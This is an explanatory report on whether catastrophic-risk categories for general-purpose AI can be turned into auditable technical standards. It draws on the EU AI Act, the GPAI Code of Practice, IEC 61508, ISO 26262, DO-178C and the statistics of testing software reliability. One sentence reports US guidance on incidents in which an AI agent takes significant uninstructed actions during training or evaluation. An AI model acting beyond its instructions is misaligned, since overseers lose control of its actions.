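# Whether catastrophic-risk categories for general-purpose AI can be written into auditable technical standards

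## What a technical standard and an audit require

A technical standard is a set of requirements, agreed and published by a recognised body, that people can use to check a product, process or organisation. An audit is a documented check of this kind, in which the auditor compares evidence with stated criteria and reaches a finding of conformity or non-conformity. Makers of lifts, medical devices and industrial machines have worked under standards and audits for decades. One branch of this practice, functional safety, deals with the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly, and it covers both hardware and software.

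General-purpose AI models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 can do a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build them into many products. Laws, codes and developers' own policies now name categories of very severe harm that these models might cause, including help with biological weapons, large cyber-attacks and loss of human control over the model. It is an open question whether anyone can write these catastrophic-risk categories into a standard that an auditor could use. The standard would have to define each category, specify how to measure a model against it, set the acceptable result and list the safeguards a developer must have. A competent auditor would then have to check whether the model and its developer meet the standard.

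### Law, standard, code and framework

The European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopted the AI Act, a binding law, in 2024 and deliberately worded much of it loosely. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) gives two examples from the rules on high-risk systems, meaning AI used in settings such as hiring, law enforcement or critical infrastructure: people must be able to oversee such a system "effectively", and its data must have "appropriate statistical properties". The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, has to judge what those words require in its own case.

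Three recognised organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, write the European standards that fill in the detail. In June 2021 CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee for AI, JTC 21, whose experts come from industry, academia and civil society through the national standards bodies. According to an FAQ from the European Commission, the EU's executive, Commission officials attend the committee's meetings but do not draft the standards. Outsiders see little of the work. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced in late November that the Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, wants the Commission to make it more transparent.

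Standards committees also prefer to avoid some decisions. Pouget and Zuhdi found that standard setters at CEN and CENELEC were reluctant to fix acceptable levels of risk to fundamental rights because they felt they lacked both the expertise and the authority. Consumer and digital-rights groups agreed, and wanted such decisions to stay within the democratic process. Committees that are reluctant to set a tolerable rate of discrimination would probably find it no easier to set a tolerable probability of mass casualties.

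A code of practice is a looser instrument than a technical standard. According to EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, the Commission chose independent experts to draft the code for the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice came out on 10 July 2025, and signing it is voluntary for providers.

The developer alone writes its safety framework, which sets out its risk categories, thresholds and safeguards, and can change it at any time. Signing the Code limits this freedom a little. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from DG CNECT, the Commission's digital department, lists four responsibilities that a signatory must allocate and then describe in its framework: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance.

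### Requirements on design, performance and process

A standard for a machine with a rotating blade behind a guard might forbid any opening in the guard wider than 6 millimetres (the figures here are invented). This is a design requirement, which fixes a feature of the product, and an inspector needs only a gauge to check it. Another clause might require the blade to stop within one second of someone opening the guard. This is a performance requirement, which fixes only the result and lets the manufacturer choose whether to use a brake, a clutch or a better motor. Such a clause is only as good as its test method, which has to specify the blade's starting speed, how worn the brake is and how many trials count.

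A process requirement applies directly to what the manufacturer does and only indirectly to the machine. It might make the company list every way a hand could reach the blade, record what it did about each, and have someone outside the design team review the list.

Performance requirements can be very exact. Pouget and Zuhdi describe a specification the Commission adopted for tests that diagnose conditions such as HIV. It sets out how many experiments to run, whether laypeople or experts should administer the test, which metrics to record and which thresholds the results must exceed. Process requirements can be exact too. In IEC 61508, the international standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, the measures a developer must take depend on which of four safety integrity levels applies. These levels grade how dependable a safety function has to be.

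*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains that in a European standard "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. An auditor can therefore record a breach only of a "shall" statement. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, says that a document containing only guidance cannot support a presumption that its user complies with the law. It also warns against including too many requirements, especially abstract ones.

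Most AI standards so far concern processes such as governance, transparency and human control, and are vague on technical specifications. Pouget and Zuhdi attribute this to the difficulty of evaluating trained models. Engineers can check each component of conventional software against its specification, but they do not design a trained model's internals by hand, so they have to judge it by testing its behaviour. Methods for doing that rigorously are still immature.

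### Hazard, risk and failure

The blade is a hazard, meaning a source of possible harm. Severity is how bad the harm would be, likelihood is how probable it is, and risk combines the two. A failure occurs when something stops doing its required job, as when the brake no longer stops the blade.

Manufacturers usually combine severity and likelihood in a three-by-three or five-by-five matrix. In Pouget and Zuhdi's example, the highest grade of severity is serious injury, permanent impairment or death, and the middle grade of likelihood covers events that will probably happen a few times in the system's lifetime. Manufacturers place each hazardous situation in a cell, and a risk acceptability policy sets which cells are tolerable and which require further measures. To reduce a risk, the manufacturer first makes the design inherently safe, then adds guards, and only then relies on warnings and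 instructions. If some risk remains, the manufacturer must show that its measures match the state of the art and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk.

A scale like this suits machines that can hurt people nearby. One death already gets the top severity grade, so a million deaths would get the same grade. Anyone using a matrix for catastrophic risks has to add higher severity grades and then assign likelihoods to events that have never happened.

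"Systematic failure" and "systemic risk" are unrelated terms. A systematic failure has a definite cause in specification, design, manufacture or operation, and goes away only when someone changes that cause. The usual example is a coding error that crashes a program whenever it receives a particular input. Systemic risk is the AI Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models, and it can arise without a systematic failure. For example, a model that gives a stranger accurate, well-organised help with a pathogen may be working exactly as its developers trained it to, and the harm comes from the capability.

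### Who does the checking

In self-assessment, which EU law calls internal control, the provider checks its own product against the criteria and declares the result. In a third-party audit, an independent body checks the product. Under many EU product laws this is a notified body, an organisation with official authority to assess products. In certification, the independent body also issues a certificate based on its audit, which customers and regulators can rely on without repeating the work. Whichever method is used, national regulators called market surveillance authorities can examine products already on sale.

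Some EU product laws let a manufacturer assess itself if it has followed the relevant harmonised standards, so whether a standard exists can determine whether the manufacturer needs a third party. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the July 2026 amendments preserve the self-assessment option. Where the product law allows it, a manufacturer does not need a third party merely because its product contains a high-risk AI system.

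Auditors can also sometimes assess products without a standard. Pouget and Zuhdi count 240 AI-based medical devices that received CE marking, the sign of conformity with European rules, between 2015 and March 2020, when no standard covered AI in such devices. Regulators were comfortable because most of the products had one narrow function and were trained on closed, well-defined datasets. They can't have the same confidence in a general-purpose model, because conventional risk management starts from an intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and a model like GPT-4 has either no intended use or a very general one.

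### Two auditors and the same evidence

Bisconti and Galisai state that all standardisation assumes independent parties can apply a method and obtain consistent results. CEN and CENELEC use the phrase "objectively verifiable" for the same idea. Any proposed clause can therefore be tested by asking whether two competent auditors with the same evidence could reach the same finding.

The 6-millimetre opening passes, and so does the one-second stop once the standard specifies the test method. The process clause passes in part, since both auditors will agree on whether the list of hazards exists and whether an outsider reviewed it. If the clause also requires the list to be "adequate", they may well disagree on whether it is.

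Auditors can measure a product against a requirement and still not know what level is sufficient. IEEE 7001-2021, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, defines five tiers of transparency that an assessor can tell apart objectively. Pouget and Zuhdi point out that the standard does not connect these tiers to any assessment of risk. Two auditors could therefore agree that a product is at the second tier but have no basis for saying whether that is enough.

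AI models are harder to test than the guard because the same model can give different outputs to the same input. Bisconti and Galisai propose requiring stable measurements instead of identical outputs. A laboratory would first measure under fixed conditions, then vary them in a controlled way that resembles real use, and report the spread and a confidence interval along with the score. Their white paper includes no trial showing that laboratories would agree. The proposal also needs a rule for results whose confidence interval includes the limit. Suppose that a model may succeed at some dangerous task in at most 20% of attempts, and two honest laboratories measure 18% and 22%, each give or take five points. Without such a rule, one auditor passes the model and the other fails it. If the rule were, for instance, that the whole interval must lie below 20%, both would fail it.

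A clause is auditable if auditors agree on whether a developer meets it, but that doesn't make the clause useful. For example, two auditors can agree perfectly about a rule that every developer must keep a document entitled "Risk Policy", even though the rule protects nobody.

### Harmonised standards and Article 40

A harmonised standard is one that CEN, CENELEC or ETSI develop at the Commission's formal request to support a particular EU law. The request specifies which legal requirements the standard must cover. For AI, JTC 21 prepares the draft, and the national bodies comment on it in a public enquiry and normally vote. Independent consultants appointed by the Commission check an annex that matches the standard's clauses to the articles of the Act. The Commission then reviews the finished text and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.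 Only publication there has legal effect. The standards organisations could in theory adopt something "gibberish, blank, or plain wrong", in the words of Adam Leon Smith's *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance*, but companies would gain no legal benefit from following it.

Article 40 of the AI Act gives a presumption of conformity to a provider that follows a standard with such a reference. Authorities must treat the provider as meeting the legal requirements that the standard covers unless they can prove otherwise. The standard is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't use it has to show how its own method meets each requirement.

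Article 40 offers this presumption for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems, but the standards now in preparation cover only high-risk systems. The Commission asked for work in ten areas: risk management, data quality and governance, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. The JRC states that the request leaves out the obligations for general-purpose models. The standards affect such a model only when someone builds it into a high-risk system, because they apply to that system as a whole.

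Even this narrower task has run late. The first request, made in May 2023, set a deadline of April 2025, and its successor set one of August 2026, according to a timeline from the Council of the EU. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* reports that in October 2025 the two organisations gave the six most delayed drafts to a small group of experts and agreed to skip the formal vote wherever the public enquiry went well, aiming to finish in the last quarter of 2026. EU legislators then postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists the late standards among the reasons.

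CEN and CENELEC approved EN 18286:2026, a standard on quality management systems, in June 2026. The Commission published its reference on 14 October, which made it the first harmonised standard under the Act, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). The standard gives providers of high-risk systems a presumption of conformity with Article 17, which covers quality management. CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, a law firm's reading of the draft, describes controls on governance, documentation, the product's life cycle and evidence that an organisation can implement and audit. These are process requirements, and auditors have long experience with quality management in other industries.

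The Commission declined to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard that also sets out a management system for AI, because the standard's goals and definitions differ from those of the Act. The JRC makes a similar criticism of international AI standards generally. They tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI, whereas the Act aims to protect other people's health, safety and rights. An auditor can therefore apply such a standard correctly and still check for the wrong risks.

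### What general-purpose models have instead

Providers of general-purpose models have had legal duties since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026. Until a harmonised standard exists, they may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance. The Commission and the AI Board, in which the member states sit, have confirmed that the Code is adequate. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. But the Commission's FAQ reserves the presumption of conformity for harmonised standards, and Mondaq's *The AI Act Code Of Practice* says that following the Code alone does not guarantee compliance. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm for general-purpose models, can still disagree with a signatory's case that it complies.

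The Code is also worded more loosely than a standard could be. Commitment 8, which covers who inside the company answers for systemic risk, should be among the easiest parts to audit. Yet DG CNECT's report devotes a full legal analysis to its literal wording, context and purpose, then adds a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1, where it finds the greatest need for clarification. With the checklist, two auditors could probably agree on whether a provider has allocated the four responsibilities. They would probably find it harder to agree on whether a provider has met Measure 8.3, which requires it to promote a "healthy risk culture".

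A standard for these models does not seem close. *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in November 2025 that the Commission was waiting to see the Code in use, which could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030. There is no public sign that the Commission had changed course by December 2026. The May 2026 version of its FAQ still describes the standards under development as specific to high-risk systems, and legal bulletins from November and December report the citation of EN 18286 without mentioning any request for a standard on models. Preparatory work could still be under way out of public view.

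The closest new documents from elsewhere cover related topics. ISO/IEC 27090:2026, published on 14 October, gives guidance on security threats to AI systems, including manipulation of training data and theft of models. Two days later, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions during training or evaluation, as Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin report in the same bulletin.

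## How functional-safety standards classify software failures

Auditors were checking safety-critical software against published standards well before anyone proposed doing the same for AI models. The most general of these standards is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a Norwegian university text, describes the doubts that led up to it. Before the 1980s, engineers built the logic of industrial safety systems from electromechanical relays, whose behaviour they could follow and verify. When programmable controllers arrived, many engineers questioned whether software belonged in a safety system. A fault could go unnoticed in a program for years until an unusual operating condition triggered it, and programs were so easy to change that an update might add new faults.

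The IEC published the first edition of IEC 61508, its functional-safety standard, in 1998 and the current edition in 2010. Part 1 sets general requirements, Part 2 covers hardware and Part 3 covers software. Manufacturers use the standard to certify products, and other committees have adapted it for process plants, railways, cars and several other industries.

### Random and systematic failures

*SIL methodology*, a guide from the engineering company ABB, uses a pressure tank as its example. When the pressure reaches 2.6 bar, a valve must open within two seconds, or the tank may rupture. This protection can fail in two quite different ways.

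IEC 61508 classes the corrosion of a contact in the circuit as a random hardware failure, meaning one that occurs at a random time because the hardware has degraded. Nobody can predict when a particular contact will fail, but a manufacturer with records on thousands of them can estimate how many will fail in a year. In *Systematic and random error in systems*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2018) quotes the standard's definitions and warns that "random" here just means that equipment breaks, and does not have its usual statistical meaning.

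Alternatively, a programmer might have typed 26 bar instead of 2.6. Every copy of the program would then always leave the valve shut at 2.6 bar. A new controller running the same program would fail too, and an engineer could reproduce the failure at will by feeding the controller a signal for 2.6 bar on a test bench. This is a systematic failure, which goes away only when someone changes its cause. The *systematic failure* entry (2014) in Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, repeats the definition in IEC 61508, under which the necessary change may even be to the documentation.

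Hardware can also fail systematically. According to the notes that Ladkin quotes, systematic failures result from human error in the safety requirements, in the design, manufacture, installation and operation of hardware, and in the design of software. A valve that is too small for its tank causes a systematic failure even if the program is perfect. According to another note, every failure of a safety-related system is either a random hardware failure or a systematic one. Programs don't corrode or wear out, so all their failures are systematic, and IEC 61508 assigns no failure rate to software.

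Ladkin points out that the dependability section of the IEC's own dictionary defines "systematic failure" differently from IEC 61508, because the committees responsible for them share almost no members. An auditor therefore has to know which definition a clause relies on.

### The four safety integrity levels

Opening the valve at 2.6 bar is a safety function, a specific job that a safety system must do. The safety integrity level (SIL) applies to this function. ABB warns against assigning a level to a whole safety system without listing its functions, since one controller may perform several functions with different levels.

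SIL 4 is the most demanding of the four levels, and each level has two bands of failure probability.

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand (low demand) | Dangerous failures per hour (high demand or continuous) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

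The choice of column depends on how often the function has to act. The tank's valve, which might have to open once in ten years, is low-demand because it is needed less than once a year on average. A guard that stops a press many times a day is high-demand, and a function that runs all the time as part of normal operation is continuous. In *Concepts and Requirements*, Lundteigen and Rausand describe SIL 2 in everyday terms as less than one failure in 100 demands for a low-demand function, or less than one in 100 years for a high-demand one.

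Mixing up the columns can be a serious mistake. ABB imagines a certificate for a safety controller that gives only the figure 2.25 × 10⁻⁵. If this is a probability of failure on demand, the controller is in the SIL 4 band. If it is a rate of dangerous failures per hour, it is too high even for SIL 1.

Lundteigen reports that some industries exclude SIL 4, the highest level, because they consider it unrealistic to build and operate a function that dependable, although many railway signalling functions meet it.

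The SIL bands apply to random hardware failures, as Lundteigen and Rausand note, so a calculation that falls in the SIL 3 band does not account for programming errors. Part 6 of the standard, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), makes the same division in its annexes. Those on hardware show how to calculate probabilities, while the one on software works through tables of development techniques.

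According to ABB, a function must pass three tests before anyone can claim a SIL for it. Its calculated failure probability must be low enough, its architecture must tolerate enough hardware faults, and its components must have sufficient systematic capability. A good result on one test doesn't compensate for failing another.

### Systematic capability and the technique tables

Systematic capability (SC) runs from SC 1 to SC 4, matching SIL 1 to SIL 4. Kenexis, which sells safety-engineering software, describes it as a measure of confidence that a device is free enough of systematic faults to serve in a function at the corresponding SIL. The rating belongs to the device but holds only if the buyer follows the device's safety manual, so an SC 3 controller installed in a way the manual forbids has no valid rating in that plant.

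A designer can sometimes reach a higher rating by combining devices. Two SC 2 elements together count as SC 3 if they are sufficiently independent and a dangerous failure requires a systematic fault in both. Two identical controllers with the same typing error would not qualify. The designer might use different technologies or methods, and has to support the claim of independence with an analysis of causes that could disable both elements. Kenexis is sceptical of this rule and disagrees with vendors who consider systematic failures unlikely once the devices are diverse. Its objection seems reasonable, since two teams working from the same wrong specification could build different devices with the same mistake.

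For software, the route to a rating goes through the tables in Part 3. The standard grades development techniques "against the required Systematic Capability", in the words of the abstract from VDE Verlag, a publisher of technical standards. Each row of a table lists a technique and each column a level. These are typical rows:

| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly typed programming language | HR | HR | HR | HR |
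| Checking of error-prone language features | – | – | HR | HR |
| Semi-formal methods for requirements | R | R | HR | HR |
| Formal methods for requirements | – | R | R | HR |

A strongly typed language lets the compiler catch certain mistakes, such as using text where the program needs a number. Semi-formal methods include diagrams with fixed rules, and formal methods express the requirements in mathematics. According to Lundteigen, the mark HR means highly recommended, and a developer who leaves out such a technique has to explain why. R means recommended, and the developer can substitute something similar without justification. A dash means no recommendation either way. NR means not recommended, and a developer who uses such a technique has to justify it. Using artificial intelligence to correct faults is marked NR from SIL 2 upwards.

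A developer can omit a technique marked HR (highly recommended), the strongest mark in the software tables, and still conform if the assessor accepts the reasons. This gives the standard some room for new methods, but an auditor has to judge the developer's reasons as well as check which techniques were used.

An annex to Part 3 grades how rigorously a developer applied a technique. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), an industry group's guide for assessors, quotes the scale. R1 involves no objective acceptance criteria, or only limited ones, as when engineers test a program from the outside and use their own judgment to assess the results. R2 involves objective criteria that can give high confidence, such as a required percentage of code covered by tests. At R3, the developer shows by systematic reasoning, such as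 a formal proof, that the software has the required property. The annex suggests R1 for SIL 1 and 2, R2 where available for SIL 3, and the highest available grade for SIL 4.

This annex is only informative, but its scale is useful for anyone drafting an auditable standard. The scale includes checks that rest on judgement, but only for the functions where a mistake matters least.

### From overpressure to a software level

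Suppose that the hazard analysis for a tank predicts dangerous overpressure 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years, and that the owner can tolerate a rupture only 0.00005 times a year, or once in 20,000 years. (The figures are invented.) If the valve's safety function is the only protection, its allowed probability of failure on demand is

0.00005 ÷ 0.1 = 0.0005.

The function may fail at most once in 2,000 demands, a probability of 0.0005. Demands come less than once a year, so the low-demand column applies, and 0.0005 falls in the band for SIL 3. Its software must therefore have systematic capability SC 3. Lundteigen reaches the same 0.0005 for a tank that overpressurises once in five years when the tolerable frequency is once in 10,000 years.

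For single-channel hardware, ABB's simplified formula multiplies the rate of undetected dangerous failures by half the time between tests to get the probability of failure on demand. If the rate for the whole function is 10⁻⁷ per hour and technicians test the function once a year, or every 8,760 hours, the probability is about 0.00044, which meets the target of 0.0005. If they test it every two years, the probability is about 0.00088. This misses the target but is still in the SIL 3 band, so an auditor who checked only the band would pass a function that fails too often.

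The architecture may also have to change. Under one of the standard's two routes, a SIL 3 function has to keep working despite one hardware fault, so the designer would add a second channel. But if both channels run the same program, with the same mistyped value of 26 bar, the second channel will not prevent the rupture. It reduces the effect of random failures, while the SC 3 requirement is meant to address the typing error.

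The owner could also add a mechanical relief valve, which opens under pressure without any electronics. Suppose the valve fails in 5% of demands and is independent of the electronic function. The electronic function may then fail in 1% of demands, because 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.05 gives the same 0.00005 ruptures a year. A probability of 0.01 is on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2, where Lundteigen advises taking the stricter level, so the software now needs only SC 2. The requirement is lower even though a rupture would be just as bad, because a SIL grades how much of the risk reduction depends on one function. The consequences affect the SIL earlier, when someone decides how often a rupture is tolerable.

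### What an auditor would ask to see

Without the relief valve, the software stays at SC 3. The 61508 Association has turned the clauses of Part 3 into numbered "targets of evaluation", each with a list of evidence the assessor should find. The 61508 Association (2023) also publishes a blank form that has columns for the check, the relevant clause, the supporting documents and the assessor's comments. For the tank, the main requests would look like this:

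| Item | Evidence at every level | Further evidence at SIL 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Development plan | A revision number, change control, a review, an approval and the names of the people responsible | Techniques that reach rigour R2 |
| Safety requirements | A unique label for each requirement and a link to the system requirement behind it | A semi-formal method or specification tool, and proof that coverage is complete |
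| Design | A modular structure that separates safety functions from everything else | A tool that can check the design automatically |
| Validation plan | Tests for every requirement and every mode of operation, with inputs, expected outputs and pass/fail criteria | A review by a more independent assessor |

The guide recommends that the assessor read a representative sample of the requirements, weighted towards areas that often cause trouble, such as timing, interfaces and complex logic. If the sample reveals problems, the assessor examines more requirements. A requirement that the developers have rewritten repeatedly is itself a warning sign, because it suggests that they never agreed on what it meant.

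These checks give an assessor two chances to find the typing error. The assessor could pick the requirement to open the valve at 2.6 bar, follow its label through the design to the program, and find 26. Or the assessor could read in the validation records that the valve stayed shut when the developers simulated 2.6 bar. But if the mistake was already in the system requirements, the program would match its specification and pass both checks. Only a review of the hazard analysis could catch it, which is one reason the standard begins with that analysis and covers the whole life cycle.

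The assessor must also be more independent at higher SILs. At SIL 1, an independent person is enough. At SIL 3, the guide advises against relying on one and recommends an independent department if the design is familiar, or an independent organisation if it is new or complex. The organisation can belong to the same company if it has separate management and resources.

Most plant owners avoid much of this work by buying certified parts. Lundteigen describes an ABB controller that the testing company TÜV SÜD has certified for SIL functions in process plants. The controller's safety manual allows one graphical programming language for functions up to SIL 3 but limits another, designed for step-by-step sequences, to SIL 2 and below. It allows a third, text-based language up to SIL 3, but without loops. The programming tool enforces some of these rules and can prevent a program that breaks them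 from being loaded. Two auditors would easily agree on whether a developer had followed rules like these.

Existing software, such as a purchased operating system, can qualify in other ways. The developer may show that its makers followed IEC 61508 from the start, have an assessor examine the process they did follow, or argue from a record of successful use. An argument from use needs auditable counts of running copies, a fault history and evidence that the new use resembles the old. Bulk licence sales don't count, because the buyers may not have installed the software. The argument from use is an exception to the usual treatment of software, since the guide also tells the assessor to compare a quantified claim with the SIL bands.

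According to Lundteigen, a typical functional safety assessment in the process industry takes one or two people only a few days to prepare, followed by one or two days of visits and interviews. The assessors spot-check the main documents and write a report listing their findings and who must act on each one.

Any competent assessor can answer some of the questions in the guide's checklist, such as whether a plan has a revision number. Others require judgement, such as whether the software requirements for self-monitoring are "adequate" and whether developers kept the safety-related parts as simple as was practicable. The assessor also has to decide whether a developer's alternative techniques meet the "spirit" of the standard, in which case they are allowed. The guide is inconsistent about tools for writing specifications, which are highly recommended at SIL 3 in one place and only recommended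 in another. Two assessors could therefore disagree about whether a developer without such a tool has to explain why. Industry has worked with this much ambiguity for many years, so an AI standard would not have to remove every judgement to be usable.

### Cars: severity, exposure and controllability

The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, derives from IEC 61508 but sets its levels differently. It has four automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A to D, with D the most demanding. Engineers list each way a function could malfunction in a particular driving situation and rate the result on three scales.

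Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure, rated from E0 to E4, is how often the car is in the situation, and E4 typically means more than 10% of its operating time. Controllability, rated from C0 to C3, is how easily the driver or others nearby could avoid the harm, and C3 typically means fewer than 90% of them could.

The standard combines these ratings in a table with 36 cells, leaving out the zero grades. The table happens to match a simple sum of the ratings, where 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower, which covers half of the cells, needs only ordinary quality management. If the steering locks at motorway speed, the ratings might be S3, E4 and C3, for a total of 10 and ASIL D. If the same fault could cause harm only in a situation that takes up less than 1% of driving time, exposure would drop to E2 and the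 result would be ASIL B.

Engineers assume that the steering locks and rate exposure only for the driving situation, so none of the scales measures how likely the lock is. They can therefore assign an ASIL to software before anyone has written it or knows anything about its failures. The ASIL then determines the methods for developing the software and the target for the hardware, which for ASIL D is fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous random failures per hour.

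The software tables resemble those in IEC 61508, with "++" for highly recommended, "+" for recommended and "o" for no recommendation. One row covers modified condition/decision coverage, a demanding form of test coverage. Suppose a program brakes if a sensor detects an obstacle and the car is moving. The tests must show that each condition can change the decision on its own. The method is recommended at ASIL A to C and highly recommended at ASIL D.

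### Aviation and the word "catastrophic"

Aviation's "catastrophic" category is probably the closest existing model for writing such a term into a standard. Guidance from the American and European regulators for large aeroplanes sorts failure conditions by their effect on the aircraft and the people in it. A failure condition is catastrophic if it would cause multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Because this definition applies to the whole aircraft, engineers can't classify a software crash in a navigation computer until they work out what it would do to the flight.

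Each category has a limit on how often the failure condition may occur. For a catastrophic one, the average probability must be of the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less, and no single failure may be able to cause it. According to the European guidance, this number is based on historical accident rates. Serious accidents from operational and airframe-related causes occurred about once in a million flight hours, and aircraft systems accounted for about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which gave 10⁻⁷ for all system failures together. They then assumed, arbitrarily by their own account, that an aircraft has about 100 potential catastrophic failure conditions, and divided by 100 to get 10⁻⁹.

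The next step follows DO-178C, the standard for airborne software that the American body RTCA published in 2011. The developer assigns the software a level based on the worst failure condition the software could cause or contribute to, and each level has a fixed list of objectives. Some objectives require independence, meaning that someone other than the author must do the checking.

| Failure condition | Limit per flight hour | Software level | Objectives | With independence |
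|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 | 30 |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 | 18 |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 | 5 |
| Minor | 10⁻³ (for reference only) | D | 26 | 2 |
| No safety effect | none | E | 0 | 0 |

Older publications often give 66, 65, 57 and 28 objectives for levels A to D, which are the counts from DO-178B, the 1992 edition.

Level A has only two more objectives than level B. Developers must achieve the same modified condition/decision coverage that ISO 26262 recommends, and they must verify any machine code they cannot trace to the source code. The larger change from "hazardous" to "catastrophic" is in who checks the work, because level A requires independence for 30 objectives and level B for 18.

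Fixed objectives give the auditor a more definite task than the menus in IEC 61508 do. A car maker could in principle omit modified condition/decision coverage with a good explanation, but a developer of level A software can't. The developer may propose another way to meet an objective, but the certification authority has to agree. For individual findings, the auditor still has to judge whether requirements are accurate and whether a review was thorough.

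The 10⁻⁹ limit is not applied to software. Engineers combine calculated hardware failure rates to show that a catastrophic failure condition is rare enough, but for software they show that they met the 71 objectives. An auditor who checks all 71 can confirm that the developers did a great deal of careful work, but has not measured how often the software fails. Nobody claims that level A software fails less than once in a billion hours.

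An AI standard could borrow this arrangement, in which categories are based on the consequences of a failure and auditors check the rigour of development. The scale would have to change, because the top category in aviation covers the loss of a single aircraft and S3 in the car standard covers a single death, whereas the catastrophic-risk categories for general-purpose models concern much larger harms. The drafters would also need a list of development practices that experts trust to keep a model from causing such harm, as aviation engineers trust the objectives of DO-178C.

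## Why software is given no failure rate, and what is audited instead

An auditor can confirm that level A aviation software met all 71 objectives of DO-178C and still not know how often it fails. The software has a failure rate because inputs that trigger its faults arrive with some frequency in service, and the program goes wrong each time. When the tolerable failure rate is very low, nobody can measure that frequency before the system enters service.

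### How long a failure-free test has to run

Suppose a program controls a machine continuously and has a constant rate of λ dangerous failures per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). A tester who sees no failures has to consider that a bad program might have been lucky. For a confidence of C, a program that fails at rate λ should have a chance of only 1 − C of getting through the test. Setting e^(−λT) equal to 1 − C gives

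T = −ln(1 − C) ÷ λ.

At 95% confidence, the test must last about three times the average interval between failures that the tester wants to claim, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. At 99%, the multiple is 4.6. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) tabulates the same two multiples.

| Claim | Failure-free running at 95% confidence | At 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
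| At most one failure in 1,000 hours | 4 months | 6 months |
| At most one in 100,000 hours | 34 years | 53 years |
| At most one in 10 million hours | 3,400 years | 5,300 years |
| At most one in a billion hours | 340,000 years | 530,000 years |

The last row is aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure condition. Demonstrating it at 95% confidence takes about 3 billion hours of testing, or 34 years with ten thousand copies running side by side. The first row is practical to test. *What do we know about software reliability?* (Thomas, 2020) gives about 200 days for the test at 99% confidence, and adds that the developer must repeat the test after any change to the software, unless there is a formal demonstration that the change can't affect reliability.

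For a function that acts only on demand, the same formula counts demands instead of hours. To claim at most one failure in 10,000 demands at 95% confidence, a tester needs about 30,000 demands without a failure. The tank in the previous section could tolerate one failure in 2,000 demands, so its tester would need about 6,000 demands without a failure. The real tank would take 60,000 years to produce that many, but a test bench that simulates one a minute would finish in just over four days. The result would be valid only if the simulated demands resembled the real ones.

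### Butler and Finelli: no shortcut through debugging or duplication

Two papers published in 1993 set out the limits of testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight system whose probability of failure in a ten-hour mission must not exceed 10⁻⁹. They assumed that every input has the same chance of triggering a failure, and argued that testing would take even longer if the chance varied. A system that just met the limit would run for an average of 10 billion hours before its first failure, which is 1.14 million years of testing with one copy or 114 years with 10,000 copies. These times are longer than those in the table mainly because the target, 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, is ten times stricter.

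Reliability growth models extrapolate from debugging records, in which failures become rarer as developers remove faults, but they still require impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli applied this method to six experimental programs. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on fewer than 0.1% after its sixth. If the trend held perfectly, it would reach the target after 23 repairs, but testers would need about 340,000 years to find the 23rd fault. For the other programs, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

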